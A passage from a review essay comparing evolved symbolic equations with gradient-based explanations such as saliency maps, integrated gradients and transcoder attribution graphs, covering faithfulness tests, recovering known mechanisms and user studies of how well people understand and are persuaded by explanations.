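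The theorem covers any test that uses an attribution to decide between two kinds of local behavior, such as a rising score and a falling one. Sensitivity is the test's lowest probability of detecting the second kind of behavior when it is present, taken over all the networks that could have it. Specificity is the corresponding probability for the first kind. For complete and linear methods,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

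A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof relies on neural networks being flexible enough to have any chosen behavior near an input while behaving differently further away. Changing the network's behavior further away, toward the baseline, can give the attribution any value.

This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows more about the network, for example that it is linear, can do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

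Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but all the methods were close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions directly by running the network many times on altered inputs. Local surrogates such as SLIME also start from the network's outputs on altered inputs, but their formulas can still be a poor description of how the network behaves near the original input.

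Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, come closer to comparing the two approaches. They generated noise-free data from 100 known physics equations, fitted ten kinds of model to it and explained each model with several attribution methods. The models included a small neural network and two evolutionary methods, Operon and ITEA. They judged each explanation by measuring how much it differed from the one the same attribution method gave for the true equation.

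The evolved equations were the most accurate models. At least one of the two methods recovered the exact equation in about 42 percent of the problems. Attributions computed from the evolved equations were also generally closest to the true ones. On harder problems, the evolved equations could be misleading. In one problem, the output depended on only one of five inputs, but a typical ITEA formula was a sum of nine cosines that used all five.

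This benchmark measures how well each model has learned physics, not how faithful an explanation is to a network. If the neural network had learned a law slightly wrong, a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would count as an error. Aldeia and de França did not fit an evolved equation to the neural network's outputs and compare it with integrated gradients for the same network, so they can't say which explains the network better.

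### Inputs unlike the training data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* how an accurate simplification can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could choose the right closing bracket. The networks generalized almost perfectly to new arrangements of brackets, but at greater depths they were right about 75 percent of the time.

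Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that the attention mechanism compares to find the matching bracket, keeping only the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in the training data. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but considerably different ones on new arrangements. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original used on harder sequences.

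Another simplification put all the attention on the single best match. It was faithful on new arrangements, but at greater depths it did slightly better than the original model, so using it to predict the original's performance there would have given overestimates.

The problem also appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions of these networks were less faithful on other programming languages than on Java. One attention head seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. With that head simplified, the network made the same prediction as the original for 75 percent of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61 percent in an unfamiliar language.

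None of these simplifications came from an evolutionary search, but the result matters for symbolic distillation because the PCA step in Tan and colleagues' work on a language model also keeps the directions with the most variation. They measured the drop in performance on Wikipedia text. The equations could do much worse on computer code, even if they fitted the compressed data perfectly, because PCA might have removed a direction that matters for code.

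Saliency has an advantage on unfamiliar inputs because a researcher can compute the gradient for any input the network can process. For the ReLU network that learned to control the cart at speeds up to 2 m/s, the gradient with respect to velocity would be about −2 at 4 m/s, while the equation's gradient would be −4. A researcher could detect the equation's error from this difference, though comparing the two outputs would also reveal it.

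Researchers can also draw a new attribution graph for an unfamiliar prompt, but the graph depends on how well the transcoder works on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* likewise reports that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on rare or unfamiliar prompts.

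### Replacing part of the network

If an explanation captures what a component does, the network should work about as well with the explanation in its place. Researchers can make this substitution with an equation or a transcoder, but not with a saliency map.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the altered model's most likely token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, but small errors accumulate from layer to layer. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator with transcoders, raises the same concern that errors can build up, both across layers and over the repeated steps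 that produce an image.

Ameisen and colleagues match the model exactly on a single prompt by adding the missing amount at each layer, but the same correction would make even a bad equation match. If a cart equation gives a score of 2.1 and the network gives 2.5, adding 0.4 makes them match in that state. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about attribution graphs, which reproduce the model's output because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders leave out.

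A more informative measure is how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from errors, which Ameisen and colleagues assess with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from features. On one example prompt, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for these transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on two small open models.

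The part that people interpret may account for much less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes circuits of interpreted features that scored 0.21 for faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good replacement either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only a block's most active neurons on each token and added a trained linear correction. This reconstructed the block's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it changed the model's predictions less. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behavior. The comparison may favor the neurons somewhat, because the linear correction was trained partly to preserve the model's predictions, while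 transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction.

The results for transcoders and evolved equations can't be compared directly, because Tan and colleagues used a different model and measure. Their description of a block was also far shorter, with eight equations instead of hundreds of thousands of features. A fair test would replace the same block of the same model with evolved equations, a transcoder and a plain linear map in turn, then compare the loss in performance for explanations of several sizes.

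### Changing values inside the network

An attribution graph predicts what should happen if a researcher turns a feature off. Ameisen and colleagues carried out many such interventions on the original model. They compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. (A value of 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order.)

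They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40 percent of the size of the effect. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting which features to test, but they poorly predict the exact size of an effect many layers later.

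Part of the reason is that a simpler graph can leave out steps. On a prompt to name Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer graph combines them into features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but if the model passes the information along step by step, it describes the wrong mechanism. A short evolved equation can also misdescribe the mechanism by leaving out steps.

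Shabalin and Piotrowski checked transcoders in another way, by comparing the gradients of a transcoder's outputs with those of the original block. This shows whether the two respond alike to small changes. The agreement came mainly from "neuron features", which closely match single neurons in the block. In late layers, these made up more than half of all feature activations in most of the models. Neuron features were also much more stable across training runs. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, roughly 94 percent of them had a close match in a second run, compared with about 9 percent of the other features. Many of the other features have clear meanings, but the evidence that the network uses them as separate parts is weaker.

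Evolved equations usually make fewer predictions about interventions. An equation for the whole cart network has no terms for the network's hidden units, so it can't predict what happens if someone changes one. An equation for a component can predict the effects of some internal changes. For example, doubling the message from one neighbor in Cranmer and colleagues' particle network would test whether the rest of the network uses the messages as forces. If it does, that neighbor's contribution to the acceleration should double.

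Passing such a test would still not identify a single mechanism. In the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues examined, different algorithms passed an intervention test perfectly.

### Recovering a known mechanism

Researchers can also build a system whose rule they know and check whether a method recovers that rule. Evolutionary search has done well on some tests of this kind, including Cranmer and colleagues' particle networks and the simplest of Zheng and colleagues' hand-written optimizers. The optimizer is the cleaner test because the known rule produced its outputs, while a particle network may not compute forces the way the simulation it was trained on does.

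For choice data, a gradient-trained alternative is a recurrent network that researchers have made simple enough to read. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, give each number in the network's memory its own small updating network. Every connection into an updating network, and every stored number, passes through a noisy channel. Keeping a channel clear enough to carry information adds to the training loss, so the network learns to use only the information that improves its predictions. Each stored number changes according to

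new value = (1 − w) · old value + w · target

where the updating network computes w and the target.

Miller and colleagues generated half a million choices from a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.3 and a β of 3, the same settings as in the rat example. The network could store five numbers, but after training only two carried information. These two closely followed the agent's values for the left and right options but were centered on 0 instead of 0.5. As in the agent, each value changed only after the agent chose that option. The network also recovered the structure of an agent that used a different learning rule. It fitted real rats' choices about as well as an unconstrained recurrent network and the best human-designed model did.

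The network's formula for updating memory already has the form of the agent's learning rule, which made the Q-learning test easier. Setting w to 0.3 and the target to the reward gives the rule exactly. The network still had to learn how many values to keep and when to change each one. Its output is a set of curves rather than an equation, so a person has to recognize the rule in them.

*Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* limits the number of units instead of penalizing information. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar fitted networks with one to four units to data from individual animals and people. On the animal data, networks with a given number of units predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of memory variables. A researcher can plot how one or two units change after each kind of trial and look for patterns such as a varying learning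 rate.

When Ji-An and colleagues fitted the networks to simulated agents, the best network had as many units as the agent had memory variables. This recovers the size of the agent's memory but not necessarily its rule, because a pair of variables can store the same information in different ways. For example, some of the rat programs stored values, while others stored sums and differences.

These networks also need more data than simple models do. They needed 500 to 3,000 choices from a subject to outperform the classical models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to about 350 for one mouse by training a large network on all the mice, then training a tiny network to match the large one's predictions for that mouse.

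Kasenberg and colleagues compared the accuracy of evolved programs and ordinary recurrent networks, but that comparison doesn't show which approach recovers mechanisms better. Miller and colleagues leave a comparison with tiny networks to future work. A direct test would give all three methods the same simulated choices and check whether each one finds the right memory variables and the right rule for updating them. A newly invented rule would be a fairer way to generate those choices than Q-learning, which a language model that writes the programs has already seen many times.

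### Using gradients and evolution together

Gradient methods are good at searching through large networks, so a researcher could use them to find a part of the network that matters. Evolutionary search, which is good at describing a relationship between a few quantities, could then find an equation for that part.

Disentangled networks are a natural place to try this because, after training on the Q-learning agent, each updating network has only a few open channels. A researcher could record one stored number before and after each update, along with the choice and reward, and have PySR search for a formula that predicts the new value from the other three quantities. A good result would replace a set of curves with something like the learning rule. Because the formula would describe the recurrent network, the researcher would still need to test it on the agent's or animal's choices.

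The same could work for some features of a language model. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers and could measure each feature's activity on every such problem. Some features responded to pairs of numbers with particular last digits, such as 6 and 9. An evolved rule for such a feature would take the two numbers as inputs, avoiding the unreadable variables in Tan and colleagues' equations for MLP blocks. It might also have prevented a mistake that Ameisen and colleagues describe. From examples of text alone, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, which would also include 7 + 8.

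Gradients can also help researchers choose between equations. Aldeia and de França point out that a researcher can differentiate an evolved equation directly, and so can easily compare its gradients with the network's at many inputs. For example, two equations may fit a set of scores equally well but respond differently to a change in velocity, and comparing their gradients with the network's would show which one responds more like the network. Wetzel builds this idea into the search by fitting equations to a classifier's gradients.

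In any of these combinations, an equation can be accurate but describe the wrong component. To guard against this, a researcher could select the component on one set of inputs, fit the equation on another, and use a third to test whether changing the component's inputs affects the whole network as the equation predicts. The researcher could also run the search on a few components that the gradient method ranked as unimportant. If their equations fit just as well, a good fit is not evidence that the gradient method found the right component.

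## What people can do with the explanations

An equation that correctly describes a network can still be useless to someone working with that network. Its usefulness depends on whether the person wants to predict the network's next output, find errors, decide when to rely on the network, change it, or get a new scientific idea from it.

### A formula of ten symbols

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, included this formula in a survey:

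(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

They asked which of four numbers was closest to the equation's output when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. Someone who notices that 3.14 is close to π can work this out. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is −1, so the answer is −41. But these inputs make the arithmetic unusually easy. If x₂ is 1, the output is about −76, which few readers could work out without a calculator.

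Now suppose the formula describes a network that sets the power of a machine. Even a reader who can't calculate its outputs can find a fault in it. The cosine is zero when x₂ is about 1.57, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. With x₁ at 8, the output jumps from about −590 when x₂ is 1.5 to about 1,330 when x₂ is 1.6. If the formula is accurate there, nobody should rely on the network in that region.

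An engineer could respond by capping the machine's power. Correcting the network itself would be harder, because the formula doesn't show which weights to change. Whether the formula gives someone a scientific idea depends on what its variables stand for. For example, if x₂ is an angle, dividing by its cosine might remind a physicist of a force on a slope. No one would recognize a familiar relationship if x₂ were a mixture of a language model's internal numbers.

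*Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* gives the usual argument for equations in science, which is that physicists can use a law such as Newton's to reason about problems far beyond the data it came from. But it says the value of symbolic regression over other kinds of machine learning "remains unproven" in healthcare.

### Measuring how hard a formula is

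Half the questions in the 2020 survey were about calculation, like the one above, or about matching a formula to its graph. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is always defined. One of these used 5·√sin(x − 3.14), with x between −1 and 1. The sine is negative for half of that range, so the square root is undefined there, and a reader can see this without calculating any outputs.

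The survey drew on 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, none of which had any meaning attached. In all, 334 people from universities, Reddit and Twitter answered eight questions each and rated their confidence. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a formula to the result, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2·nodes − 0.5·operations − 3.4·functions − 4.5·nestings

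Here "functions" counts operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and "nestings" counts how often one of these applies directly to another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9. Putting a sine around a cosine lowers it by 8.6, about as much as adding ten variables.

The score is only a rough guide. It accounts for about half of the variation in answers about formulas it was not fitted to, and its average error is 26 percentage points. It also combines the two kinds of question, so it can't be used to identify a formula that is hard to calculate but easy to check for faults.

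Even so, it shows why a node count can mislead. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2024), in *SRBench++*, point out that a chain of nested functions can be shorter than a sum of separate ones but harder to reason about. This table compares two formulas of that kind, using the survey score and Halstead effort, the code-length measure from the behavioral programs:

| Formula | Nodes | Halstead effort | Survey score (higher is easier) |
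|---|---|---|---|
| sin(cos(√x)) | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| sin(x) + √x·cos(x) | 8 | 155 | 65 |

The nested formula is much simpler by node count and Halstead effort, but harder by the survey score. The seven-point difference is small compared with the score's average error, but the same pattern appeared across many formulas in the survey, where nesting mattered far more than length.

The survey didn't include programs with memory, so it can't show whether Halstead effort predicts how well people understand evolved behavioral programs. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues report that some of their programs were hard to parse and others gave intriguing insights, but that is their own impression.

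Virgolin and colleagues also ran a search that used their score instead of the node count. On nine of 13 datasets, the most accurate formulas it found had significantly lower test error than those from a search that minimized nodes. They were often slightly longer, with fewer nested functions. The researchers call them arguably more interpretable, but did not show them to survey respondents.

### Learning what one reader prefers

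A physicist may find a cosine easier to read than a nurse does, so one interpretability score can't suit everyone. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) built a search that learns one user's preferences while it runs. The user sees two formulas at a time and clicks the one they find easier to interpret. A small neural network learns from the clicks to estimate interpretability, and the search optimizes this estimate alongside accuracy.

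They tried this with 61 engineering students on data about Boston house prices and German loans. Each run took about ten minutes. Afterwards, the students compared formulas from their own runs with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used the survey score or the node count, without knowing which was which.

When the formulas were simple, it hardly mattered how the search had measured interpretability. Among more complex formulas for house prices, people preferred the personalized ones by nearly 15 percentage points over those found with the survey score and 20 over those found with the node count. For loans, they preferred the personalized formulas to the survey-score ones by 10 points, but preferred the node-count ones to the personalized ones by about 7. The loan formulas were mostly sums and differences, so counting nodes was probably enough. Virgolin and colleagues call the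 overall preference for personalized formulas "only marginal".

The students' rankings were closer to one another than to a ranking by node count. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and random rankings average 1, two students' rankings differed by about 0.13, and a student's ranking differed from the node-count ranking by about 0.25. Some of the agreement between students may come from the method, which first trained every student's network on the 2020 survey score.

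In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 42 students and got the opposite result. On average, the students preferred the formulas that were not personalized. The researchers had given the neural network a more general description of each formula so that the method could also work for decision trees and other programs, but the network then needed more clicks to learn from. The students gave only about 50 each, compared with about 100 in the earlier study. They were unpaid, and the researchers suspect they weren't very engaged.

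Both experiments measured preference rather than understanding. The students never had to predict an output or find a fault, so they could have preferred a formula they misread. They also knew nothing about house prices or credit, and in the first study the variables had no names.

### One expert's trust

In *SRBench++*, De Franca and colleagues ran symbolic regression methods on records of COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York state. An infectious disease expert then judged the best equation from each method for each forecast. The expert rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5.

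This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The only expert was also an author of the paper. The expert saw each equation alongside its accuracy, its simplicity score, plots of its forecasts and the name of the method that produced it, so the rating wasn't a judgment of the equation alone. The paper's main results combine trust with accuracy and simplicity, so the overall scores (5.75 for the winning method, uDSR, and 4.17 for PySR, which came sixth of eight) don't show which equations the expert trusted most.

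The forecasting task is also unclear. The 2024 paper says the equations predicted cases two weeks ahead. An earlier version, *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), describes predicting only one day ahead but reports the same scores. An expert might reasonably trust a simple equation to predict tomorrow's cases but not those in two weeks.

The winning equation for deaths was nearly linear, with one product of two variables, and De Franca and colleagues call it plausible. They found the judging difficult because the expert first had to decide what makes an equation interpretable and then apply that standard to many equations in turn. Comparing every pair would have been more consistent, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of equations.

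### Maps, local formulas and prediction

Studies of gradient-based explanations have tested people's understanding more directly. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to learn how an image classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some also saw maps of the important parts of the first five images, but nobody saw maps during the tests, where a map might have given away the answer.

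The study used three classifiers. The first separated huskies from wolves by looking at the background, the second separated two families of leaves that untrained people can't tell apart, and the third often confused two species of fox. For the dogs and foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so naming the animal correctly was no help. This table shows participants' accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, so 1 means that the maps made no difference:

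| Type of map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the regions that matter in a late layer. Occlusion covers parts of the image to see what changes, without using gradients.

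Grad-CAM helped most with the biased classifier. After the second session, people who had seen its maps predicted 86 percent of the classifier's answers, compared with 66 percent for people without maps. A map that highlights the snow beside a husky is easy to interpret. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly improved people's predictions for the leaves. None of the maps helped with the foxes.

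Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image affect a classifier's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the shape, size or color matters. Their results support this, since maps were least useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. An equation could supply the missing detail if its inputs were measurements such as ear length, but an equation in raw pixels would be no better than the map and probably worse.

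A common test of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would help people. The test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Some of the maps that scored best were among the least useful to people. This is evidence against using that score in place of a user study, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. A map can highlight the right pixels and still be too scattered for a person to learn anything from it.

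Participants predicted outputs in all three of the cases that Colin and colleagues describe as finding bias, learning a strategy and understanding failures, and did not have to say that the classifier was using snow.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well people could predict a network's answers with the help of explanations, using movie reviews and a table of personal incomes. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. In one test, students studied explained examples and then predicted the network's answers for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the network's answer to a changed version of that input. None of the five explanation methods used the network's gradients, though one method was itself a network trained by gradient descent. It explained each answer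 by showing a similar example.

Only two improvements were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 percent, and the method based on similar examples raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 10 points. The paper's main results include 20 such comparisons, so one of the two could easily be due to chance.

The LIME result matters for symbolic hypotheses because LIME's explanation is a short formula, here a weighted sum of five features. The result is some evidence that local formulas can help people predict a network's answers when the variables have familiar names such as age and occupation. LIME didn't clearly help with movie reviews, where each variable was a word.

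*ALMANACS* (2023) replaces the human reader with an automated predictor, which uses explanations to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers. The test questions differ systematically from the explained ones, so the predictor can't succeed by interpolating between familiar cases. The paper also points out that if a language model is usually right, a good argument for the right answer will help predict its answer, even if the argument has nothing to do with how the model works. The same could happen with human readers, which is a good reason to include many cases the model gets wrong, as Colin and colleagues did. For equations, an automated predictor's success doesn't show that people could use the explanation, since a computer can easily evaluate expressions that are hard for people, such as sin(cos(√x)).

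### Noticing when the model is wrong

A person who can predict a model's output may still not notice when that output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in randomized experiments with 3,800 people. The model made the same predictions for every participant, but it used either few or many input features, and only some participants could see how it worked.

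People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much information to take in.

Videau did find two real faults by reading a short formula for a spacecraft's engines, but that was a different task. Videau was examining the rule itself for missing variables, with no deadline and no particular landing to judge. The participants had to judge individual predictions, and a sensible rule can give a silly answer in an unusual case. Someone checking the rule's arithmetic may pay less attention to what is unusual about the case. If so, an evolved equation would be more useful to an engineer reviewing a system before its release than to an operator who sees the equation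 beside every output.

### Names that persuade

Evolved programs can have another problem that formulas in x₁ and x₂ don't, because someone has to name their parts. Suppose the program for the rat with two ports contains one of these lines:

```
value[other] = value[other] * (1 - forget)    # memory fades
value[other] = value[other] * (1 - loyalty)   # commits to its choice
```

The lines do the same arithmetic, so they fit the rat's choices equally well, but one reads like a theory of memory and the other like a theory of commitment. A reader who learns that the program predicts better than the best expert model may credit whichever theory the name suggests.

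The risk is greater when a language model writes both the code and the comments, because it can attach a respectable idea to almost any line. The comment then looks like independent support for the code, even though the same model wrote both. In a program that Kwon and colleagues print, for example, a comment about optimism described a line that leaked the answer. The automatic test that Kasenberg and colleagues ran on their rewritten programs can't catch a misleading name, because names don't affect outputs.

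People may not notice that they have been persuaded. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Students gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined four methods, but these didn't clearly improve their predictions. None of the study's explanations contained invented names, so it doesn't show how much a name like `loyalty` would add.

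Still, descriptive names are useful because they suggest meanings beyond the program's arithmetic, which gives researchers more to test. The code above tracks choices but not the time between them. If the parameter measures forgetting, a longer pause between choices should lower the other port's value further, but if it measures commitment, the pause should make little difference. An experimenter could test this by varying the pause, but would be unlikely to think of doing so if the parameter were called `q7`.

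The names in a program are useful as long as readers treat them as predictions. A researcher could remove the names and comments and ask several people, or a different language model, to describe what the program does. If they propose different theories, the original name reflected a choice by whoever wrote it.

### Comparisons still to make

These experiments don't show whether evolved formulas or gradient-based explanations are more useful to people. Colin and colleagues tested maps but no formulas, and Hase and Bansal tested LIME's formulas but no evolved ones. Both studies of personalized search compared formulas only with other formulas. The equations in *SRBench++* described an epidemic rather than a trained network.

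A direct comparison would test several groups of people on the same network. One group would see only examples of its answers, and each of the others would also see an evolved formula, a gradient-based explanation or an explanation from LIME. The network should have a known fault, such as rejecting every loan applicant under 25. Participants would predict its answers to new cases, decide when to overrule it, and say what is wrong with it. The study should include all three tasks because the formula might help people name the fault but make them slower to overrule a bad decision.

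Two smaller experiments would address the measures that searches now rely on. In the first, researchers would give people evolved programs with different levels of Halstead effort and test how well they predict the outputs. In the second, two groups would see the same program, one with descriptive names and the other with neutral names, and researchers would measure both accuracy and confidence. If descriptive names raised confidence but not accuracy, that would be direct evidence that readable code makes people more confident than they should be.

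The simpler tests are affordable. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one explanation method on one classifier costs about $50. Testing whether an equation gives scientists new ideas would cost far more, because it requires experts in the subject and enough time for them to follow up on the ideas.
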